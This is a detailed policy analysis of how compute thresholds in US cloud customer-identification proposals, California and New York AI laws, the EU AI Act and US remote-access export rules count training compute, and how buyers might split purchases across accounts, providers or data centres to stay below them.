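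Splitting a purchase would not have avoided the identity check, which had no minimum size. The reports on AI training would have been easier to avoid this way. As Mondaq describes them, they covered transactions in which a foreign person used US cloud services to train a large model that might help with cyber attacks. Each provider would have reported on its own transactions. The ownership details could have helped a provider link several accounts to one parent company, but if a training run was split between two providers, they would have had no combined total.

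On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order. A March 2025 notice on GovInfo, the US government's document service, confirms this and lists the 2021 order without indicating that it had also been revoked. The proposed identity checks were therefore still supported by a presidential order at that point, but the reports on AI training no longer were. It is unclear whether Commerce will finish the rule, and the notice does not establish the rule's status in late 2026.

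California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered American customers too. It applied chiefly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. When a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the cluster's operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

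SB 1047 referred to a customer rather than an account, so an operator might have had to combine accounts that it knew belonged to the same customer. But the bill did not specify how to link accounts or over what period to add up their use, and it did not require operators to pool their figures. A customer who used half the compute needed to trigger the duty at each of two unrelated operators could have avoided triggering it at either.

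### Privacy, cost and competition

The plan to identify every foreign cloud customer drew criticism before Commerce published its rule. In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president, objected that the plan would do little against cyber attacks, intrude on privacy and make US providers less competitive, Heim and colleagues report. Those who favour a high threshold say most of this criticism does not apply to their proposal.

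In their comment, Heim and Egan respond to the privacy objection by arguing that providers can count compute from billing data and the type of cluster a customer orders, without seeing any code or data. Heim and colleagues add that frontier developers are nearly all companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This response is persuasive for usage figures but weaker for identity checks, which collect the home addresses of owners and key staff. It also does not resolve the privacy objection to the Commerce proposal, under which a foreign student on a free trial would have given up anonymity.

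A rule that identifies every customer is hard to avoid by splitting purchases, but it takes anonymity from millions of people who will never train a large model. A high threshold lets those people stay anonymous, but it also lets large buyers avoid identification by splitting their purchases, so providers have to link accounts and exchange information to detect them.

Reporting foreign customers to the US government raises a further difficulty, because the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

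The next objection is cost. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules cost US and Canadian institutions $56.7 billion in 2022. They reply that banks must check every customer, while a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect only a few buyers, each with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. Some companies may say they already investigate customers of that size. Heim and Egan answer that a legal duty would make the checks consistent and let the government see the results.

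That reply depends on the threshold staying high. Seferis and Fist suggest screening single jobs at 10^24 operations, which cost about $3.5 million at the prices Heim and Egan used. Many ordinary companies can spend that much, so looking for split runs at this level would mean examining far more customers.

Small providers might also find the rules harder to bear than large ones would. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider without enough chips to take a customer over the threshold would have no duties. The Commerce proposal had no such limit and would have covered small resellers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new requirements could keep small firms out of the market and strengthen the largest cloud companies. They propose that public bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, help develop open tools that any provider can use. Exempting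 small providers would lower their costs further, but it would leave their sales out of the total.

The last objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim accept the risk but think it will grow slowly, because US companies own most of the world's large data centres. Customers are also discouraged from moving by laws that require data to stay in a particular country and by the delay in reaching distant servers. Providers might also shift foreign data centres to companies outside US control. The Commerce proposal would have made one version of this easier because, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* points out, it did not cover US providers' foreign subsidiaries.

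Supporters want other countries to adopt the same checks, perhaps through a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues also discuss a "club" in which only countries that supervise their cloud providers can buy advanced chips. They warn that this could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips. Governments may also have less reason to cooperate than they do against money laundering, because a country with light rules could attract AI companies.

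Heim and Egan would use the six-monthly regional figures to watch for customers leaving, and would consider stricter export controls if many did. But those figures cover only US providers, so they would show the same fall in sales whether a customer moved to a foreign competitor or finished training its model.

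## The case for developers counting all the compute behind a model

A cloud provider can total only the compute it sells. A rule on developers instead counts all the compute used for a model, wherever the developer bought it. If the 200 jobs in the earlier example trained one model, the customer must declare 10^26 operations, regardless of its four accounts and its reseller. Splitting the purchases can still help a developer who ignores the rule, because no single seller's records show the total.

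### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act counts cumulative training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once that total exceeds 10^25 operations. Developers must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Around 20 models appeared to exceed the threshold at the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

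The act does not specify much of what "cumulative" covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

A developer has to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its compute use for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds 10^25. The customer with 200 jobs would pass 10^25 with its 21st job, in March of the first year. But it planned all 200 from the start,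 so the two-week notification period would begin before the first job ran.

If the jobs trained 200 separate language models instead, each would use 5×10^23 operations. That is far below 10^25 but above 10^23, the level at which the European Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. For every model it put on the EU market, the customer would then need a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, usually, technical documentation.

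A company that hires another to develop a model and then sells it under its own name is still responsible for the model. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the total compute, but it must prove this and cannot rely on the safeguards it has added.

### What goes into the sum

Under the Commission's general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). If the synthetic data is not public, the developer counts the compute used to generate all of it, including discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100.

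The developer doesn't count compute used for tests that only measure what the model can do, or for work it learned from without changing the model, such as exploratory research. The developer also leaves out the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

Failed training runs are on neither list. If a developer abandons a run and starts from scratch, the new model benefits only from what the developer learned, so the run probably doesn't count under the general rule. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the operations up to that copy shaped the final model and should count. It is less clear whether operations performed after that copy and then discarded should count.

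When one model is trained on the outputs of another, a process called distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm article, counts the original model's compute toward a smaller version of it. This may have some basis when a developer distils its own model, since the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. But the Commission explicitly excludes the compute of a parent model that belongs to another company.

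### One model's total, line by line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 14 trillion tokens, 100 billion of which are synthetic. To get the synthetic tokens, the developer bought a trillion tokens of output from another company's model through an API and kept the best tenth. At $10 per million tokens, the full trillion would have cost $10 million.

The Commission accepts both estimation methods introduced earlier, one based on weights and training tokens and the other on chip-hours. The guidelines give no formula for the compute used to generate data, but a common approximation is two operations per weight per token, a third of the figure for training. The table assumes that the API model uses 600 billion weights for each token it generates, and that H100s run at 34 per cent of their peak, as before.

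| Item | Basis of the estimate | Operations | In the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 100 billion weights × 14 trillion tokens | 8.4×10^24 | Yes |
| Synthetic data bought through the API | 2 × 600 billion weights × 1 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^24 | Yes, including the discarded 90 per cent |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1,500 H100s for 30 days | 1.3×10^24 | Yes |
| Early run, abandoned and restarted from scratch | Developer's log | 5×10^23 | Probably not |
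| Safety tests | Developer's log | 2×10^23 | No |
| Training of the API seller's model | Unknown to the buyer | Perhaps 4×10^25 | No |
| **Total** | | **1.1×10^25** | |

The model is over the threshold because of the API purchase. The total would be below the threshold without that purchase (9.7×10^24) or if only the tokens that the developer kept were counted (9.8×10^24). If the developer had bought no data, the model would be over the threshold only if the abandoned run were counted, which would raise the total to 1.02×10^25.

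The total is the same whether the developer bought the tokens through one account or fifty. But the developer may not know how large the API model is, because companies that sell access to closed models often keep this secret. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token instead of 600 billion, the purchase adds only 2×10^23 operations and the total falls to 9.9×10^24. The developer therefore can't be sure whether it has to notify, even though it knows exactly how many tokens it bought and what it paid. Publishing the synthetic data would also remove the compute used to generate it from the total, although the developer's model would be just as capable.

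The European Commission allows for some of this uncertainty by requiring an estimate to be accurate only to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 7.8×10^24 in good faith for a model that actually took slightly more than 10^25. Near the threshold, no one can tell from the estimate alone whether an error was honest or self-serving, so the working behind the estimate matters more than the estimate itself. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions.

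### When another firm changes the model

A developer that improves its own model keeps adding to the same compute total, even after release, but an unrelated firm that modifies the model starts a new count. The Commission normally treats that firm as the developer of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the model in the table, a third is about 3.6×10^24 operations. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

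The one-third rule spares the many firms that adapt a model for a particular job, but it leaves a gap. Suppose the original model took 9×10^24 operations to train and a second firm adds 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.15×10^25, but the original developer stayed below 10^25 and the second firm added less than a third of the original compute. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify. The guidelines also don't explain whether successive modifications by different firms add up.

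The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls it forward-looking. The threshold is also only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification changed a model significantly. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, who counts as having made the change depends partly on who controls the weights.

### California and New York

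California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. This counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was narrower. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that it would apparently have ignored fine-tuning unless the starting model was already above 10^26 operations.

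SB 53 is less clear about work that several firms share. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A firm that adds 2×10^25 operations to another company's model, itself trained with 9×10^25, therefore seems to fall outside the definition, although the finished model's total is above 10^26. The law also doesn't mention synthetic data, so the API purchase in the table might not count in California.

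SB 53's fuller duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

New York's RAISE Act originally used spending instead. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It valued compute at market prices for cloud services, so getting a discount or owning the chips would not have lowered the figure. Adding up spending across models would have made little difference, because the bill's main definition of a frontier model already required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. One such model was enough to pass the spending test. The total would have mattered mainly for developers of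 distilled models, which the bill covered starting at a compute cost of $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, a change she presented as a way to give the two states a common standard. New York also adopted California's wording on fine-tuning. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

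The revenue test is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts, and splitting purchases doesn't affect the result. But it can miss a new company with wealthy investors and few customers. Such a company could spend $1 billion on training and still avoid the duties of a large developer in both states if its revenue were below $500 million. The original New York test would have covered it.

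### Compute that a narrow definition leaves out

A developer can report its training compute truthfully and still have a model more capable than one would expect from that figure. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four ways this can happen. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and their American examples are SB 1047 and Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked.

The simplest case is fine-tuning, where they think counting all the compute would be impractical. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and tens of thousands of modified models are in circulation. They would count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original, in one step or several combined.

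The 15 per cent comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15, so error falls slowly as compute grows. Repeated measurements of that error vary by about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent before it is clearly real. Cutting error by 2 per cent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, rounded up to 15.

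This rule can give a different total from the European cumulative rule. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.1×10^25, the fine-tuning is 12 per cent of the original. Because that is below 15 per cent, the total stays at 9×10^25 under this rule, while the cumulative rule makes it 1.01×10^26. Leaving out the fine-tuning saves developers some bookkeeping, but it is justified only if small amounts of fine-tuning add little. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite an exception, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

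The next gap is the reuse of existing models, including distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of up to about ten. They would regulate a derived model whenever its parent is above the threshold, even if the developer never releases the parent. When the parent is below the threshold, they would take the compute saved into account. Their rule for parents above the threshold would cover the API-trained model in the table if training its parent took 4×10^25 operations. The Commission instead excluded the parent's training.

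The factor of ten is uncertain. Some of its supporting examples compare model sizes, and a distilled model that is a tenth as large may also be less capable. In one set of experiments that compared models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of their estimates come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

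A developer can also enlarge a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch, which they estimate saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. They would add the saved compute to the model's total when comparing it with the threshold. The EU now requires developers to count the compute behind any existing weights they build on, but not the compute saved by reusing those weights.

The last gap is inference. A model can often give better answers if it does more computing on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They want thresholds to account for this, but a developer can hardly include inference in a training total, because much of it happens after release and depends on how customers use the model.

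### Checking a self-reported total

The developer in the example could get below 10^25 by leaving either the API purchase or the fine-tuning out of its count. A regulator needs evidence that the developer did not plan to get below the threshold this way.

A regulator can check the developer's figure by comparing the two methods of estimation. The 8.4×10^24 operations of the main run should take about 6.9 million H100-hours, or some 3,200 chips for 90 days. If the developer's cloud invoices show 12 million chip-hours over the period, the regulator can ask what the other 5.1 million were for, since they may have gone on research or another model. The regulator can also compare the figure with invoices for the API tokens, energy bills and staff records of training runs.

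Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand such information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, it can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the developer.

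The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the Commission can demand for an evaluation, including access to the model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and any access the developer's own staff have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

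Access to the weights would confirm that the model in the table has 100 billion parameters, but it would not show how many tokens the developer trained it on or that the developer threw away 900 billion synthetic tokens. The Commission depends on documents for those figures. It sends formal requests to the developer, not to the cloud providers and API sellers that supplied it, so it may not catch a developer who leaves out one supplier's invoices. Totals from cloud providers would help because the providers don't know what the developer has told the regulator.

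Employees are another source of information, since an engineer who worked on the omitted fine-tuning would know that the declared total was too low. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations, and another for businesses that build on their models. California also protects employees who report violations, but SB 53 gives no state agency a right to inspect a model's weights and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

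The Commission used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted in October, when the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

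The first requests seem to have had little to do with compute. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about security, outside evaluation, monitoring after release, copyright and summaries of training data, but mentions none about total training compute. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so a developer that understated its total might have received the shorter list.

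Checking compute totals would also take staff time from other work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit and can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, so the Commission has a way to act even if the developer reported a low compute figure.

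The rules are harder to apply to models that a developer keeps to itself. The notification duty can begin before training does, but a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer could therefore train a very large model, use it only to produce data for a smaller one, and release the smaller one. The larger model's training would not count toward the smaller model's total.

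## The case for limiting the computing capacity supplied to a group of customers

A government that doubts developers' own counts of the compute they use can limit their supply of chips instead, either when an exporter ships them or when a data centre rents them out. Developers need chips to train a model even if they leave the training run out of their records. Chips are physical goods with invoices and customs papers, and their capacity stays the same whatever they are doing, so nobody has to prove which jobs belonged to one model. But a capacity limit applies equally to training runs and weather forecasts, and enforcing it still requires knowing who uses the chips.

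The United States has written two such rules since January 2025. The first limited shipments to each recipient and each country. The second, in force since November 2026, requires a licence when foreign data centres supply more than a set amount of computing capacity to companies from China and other listed countries.

### A yearly allowance for each recipient

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three groups, which are described in Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Most buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could receive unlimited chips. Buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. It could raise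 this allocation to as much as double by giving the US government security commitments.

Small buyers could use the exception described earlier to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to each recipient, not each exporter, so ten small orders from ten exporters counted the same as one order of the same total size.

That works only if someone knows the total. The recipient knew everything it had received, but each exporter knew only its own shipments. To stay within the exception, an exporter would have had to ask the recipient what it had already bought that year, or rely on the government to combine every exporter's records.

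A limit per recipient also gives buyers a reason to split purchases among more recipients. Thirty recipients that each reached the limit would have received 807 million TPP in a year, slightly more than the default allocation for a whole country. If one company had controlled all thirty, an exporter could have discovered this only by tracing their ownership. The exception's allowance also reset every January, and chips already delivered did not count against it, so a recipient that used all of it for three years would have owned about 5,100 H100s.

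Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but the bureau announced that month that it would drop the rule. It never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how well the tracking would have worked.

A limit on a whole market still applies when purchases are split among many recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) limits exports of certain chips to China and Macau to half of US shipments of the same product. Dividing an order among many Chinese buyers doesn't change the total exported, which the exporter can calculate from its own sales. However, one buyer could receive most of the chips.

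### What the November 2026 rule requires

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers as data centres there served Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026),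 WilmerHale takes this attribution as a sign that government departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

New section 744.24 of the export regulations covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that these items are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is also on the list. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

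The rule is based on the headquarters of a company's ultimate parent as well as its own, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. The same test has applied to chip purchases since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

But suppliers must look beyond the parent and learn whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review reports that this is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a business. A Chinese investor with a 30 per cent stake in a Singapore company might not be its ultimate parent, but the stake should still come up in the data centre's checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant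 Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies that someone in a listed country owns or controls. The limits of the parent test are therefore open to argument.

The rule also applies to chips after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement.

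Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", although the bureau seems to mean the 12 million TPP figure. The rule also does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

The exemption for recommender systems covers those that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so an online shop could lose the exemption by running a chatbot on the chips that rank its products, because the data centre would no longer be providing computing power only for recommendations.

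The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. The January 2024 proposal to identify foreign cloud customers would have covered those data centres. Tokens bought through an API do not count toward the 12 million TPP either, although the rule can apply to a firm that uses rented chips to train or supply models for covered companies.

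### How much computing 12 million TPP provides

Because TPP measures capacity, the permitted number of chips falls as chips become faster. National Law Review estimates how much hardware it takes to exceed the limit.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

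At 40 per cent of their peak speed, slightly above the 34 per cent assumed so far, 758 H100s perform about 3×10^17 operations a second, or about 2.6×10^24 in 100 days. That is roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than 3 per cent of 10^26. The same chips would need just over a year to reach 10^25 and, as in the earlier example, more than a decade to reach 10^26.

A limit on capacity deals well with jobs that run one after another, and the data centre does not have to keep records of what the customer did two years ago. To finish sooner, the customer needs to use more chips at the same time, and the limit restricts that number.

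Work that runs in parallel at several sites is harder to control, because the rule limits each data centre or linked group of data centres but sets no worldwide limit. At the same speed, eleven unlinked data centres, each providing almost 12 million TPP, could together supply 10^26 operations in a year. Supplying them in 100 days would take 39 data centres. Using so many sites would make the run slow to arrange and likely to attract attention, but no data centre would exceed the limit.

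### Whose access counts together

Lawyers agree that the rule measures capacity at one data centre or across linked ones, but their descriptions differ on whether to combine the capacity used by all the covered companies there. The Bureau of Industry and Security is inconsistent in the rule's preamble, referring to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. WilmerHale and Jones Day refer to companies or entities in the plural, which suggests a shared limit. Katten and an earlier article in National Law Review refer to access for "a company", which suggests a separate limit for each one.

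The difference matters for splitting, as a few cases with H100s show.

| Who rents the chips | If covered companies share one limit | If each company has its own limit |
|---|---|---|
| One covered company rents 1,000 in one data centre | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Two unrelated covered companies rent 500 each in one data centre | Licence needed | No licence |
| One covered company rents 500 in each of two linked data centres | Licence needed | Licence needed |
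| One covered company rents 500 in each of two unlinked data centres | No licence | No licence |

A shared limit fits the rule better. "Aggregate TPP" is a sum over a group of chips, and the licence requirement depends on how much the data centre provides, so the natural total is everything it provides to covered companies. But an operator could use the singular wording to argue for the other reading, and the bureau has not settled the question. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve covered companies from those that serve everyone else, which would at least make the total easier to calculate.

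With a shared limit, a buyer gains nothing by opening more accounts or founding more companies, as long as the data centre recognises each of them as covered, even if it doesn't know that they belong together. This is an advantage over the schemes for cloud providers, where a missed link between four accounts could hide most of a training run. The advantage disappears if each company has its own limit. Four subsidiaries of one Chinese parent might then each get 12 million TPP, because the parent test determines which companies are covered, not whether to combine their use.

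On either reading, a buyer can stay below the limit by using data centres that are not linked, meaning they do not share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Digital links count as well as physical ones, according to Morrison Foerster. The provision responds to a change in how companies build data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that companies now connect buildings, campuses and regions because a single site may lack the power or space for the largest clusters. Google, for example, plans to treat a whole campus as one system.

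The definition fits one company's campus well. It is less clear whether it covers a customer that rents chips from two unrelated operators and uses its own software to pass training updates between them. The customer has joined the two sites for its training run, but the operators share nothing and may not know about each other. The definition seems to describe how the operators run their facilities, so it may miss this case.

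Access is also harder to measure when cloud customers share chips. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that many customers may use the same chips and that work may move between facilities. If a provider has a pool of 2,000 H100s and gives chips to whichever customer asks first, a covered company that uses 100 on average might be able to use all 2,000 when no one else needs them. The provider would be supplying 31.7 million TPP if "access" means the most the company could use, but 1.6 million if it means average use. A contract that capped the company at 700 chips would keep the figure below the limit on both measures.

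### Measuring a share instead of a total

The bureau also relies on section 744.23, a rule from 2023. As the bureau now interprets it, a supplier needs a licence to export chips to a data centre if a covered company will be the centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute.

A limit on the share of a data centre's compute supplied to a group of customers catches some small data centres that section 744.24 misses. If one Chinese company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it has 60 per cent of the compute but only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the 12 million threshold. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre with 20,000 is well above that threshold but has only 5 per cent of the compute.

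Nvidia reportedly has a similar policy and refuses to sell to firms that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia counts all Chinese customers together, whereas the bureau checks for a single primary user. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 40 per cent of a data centre, neither would be its primary user, but Nvidia would count 80 per cent and refuse the sale.

Limiting the share of compute does not limit the amount well, though. A firm with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay under half. That is more than the roughly 38,000 needed to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. The firm could also lower the percentage by finding more customers elsewhere, while renting just as many chips to Chinese companies. The limit of 12 million TPP avoids both problems.

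### What suppliers are expected to know

Both sections depend on what the supplier knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot defend itself by saying it was not certain. Under section 744.24, the supplier must also obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to show this information to the bureau. If the data centre withholds it, the supplier is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

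The banking rules can reward a bank for not asking, but a chip supplier that never asks puts its own sale at risk. The supplier also has some power to get an answer, because the data centre wants the chips.

The supplier relies on the data centre's account of its customers, and much of the information in that account comes from the customers themselves. A false answer that looks complete may raise no doubts. The supplier also asks mainly at the time of sale, but a data centre can change its customers within hours. The rule makes the data centre's operator responsible for later changes. The operator can see those changes, but it also earns rent from the customers.

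The government will itself collect figures for some countries. The November 2026 rule separately requires a licence to send any quantity of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report every month. According to National Law Review, these reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the quantity of each product, its TPP and the date.

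With those reports, the bureau could add up what one parent company receives from all its suppliers, which no exporter could have done under the AI Diffusion Rule. But the reports only cover recipients with US parents, so the bureau will learn little from them about the local firms that worry it most. For those firms, it will have licence applications instead.

### Megaspeed and the difficulty of tracing chips

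The investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, gives some idea of how long tracing can take. Megaspeed sells Chinese companies the use of chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* gives the official timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia added Megaspeed to its list of companies it will not sell to. Commerce agents inspected sites with Singapore police, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

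That investigation was still open in November 2026. In a joint statement, the two departments referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country. Malaysia is investigating whether chips left its territory.

Nvidia's records could show what it sold to Megaspeed but not who used the chips or where they ended up. Investigators needed inspections and a second government's help to pursue those questions. The new rule would require a supplier to ask about a data centre's customers before the sale, which could reveal a rental business like Megaspeed's much earlier. It would help less with chips that leave the data centre. Anyone adding up rented capacity has to assume that the chips are where the paperwork lists them, and would miss any that had been diverted.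 Some senators want Commerce to track the physical chips.

The case also raises doubts about how willing the parties are to act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China. The Korea Times reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. A chip exporter that has to question its own customers loses revenue if it does the job well. A cloud provider that counts the compute of a developer it has invested in has a similar conflict of interest.

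### Objections to the rule

Lawyers who advise the industry doubt that the bureau has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale notes that the bureau once advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, and if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

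The bureau presents the rule as a "logical extension" of its existing controls on chips. That argument is good for new exports, where a supplier ships a physical product and the government may ask what it is for. It is weaker for chips that arrived abroad years ago. The bureau treats a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer" within the country, even though the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner. A court might accept the argument for new exports but reject it for chips already abroad. The limit would then apply only to data centres that want more American chips.

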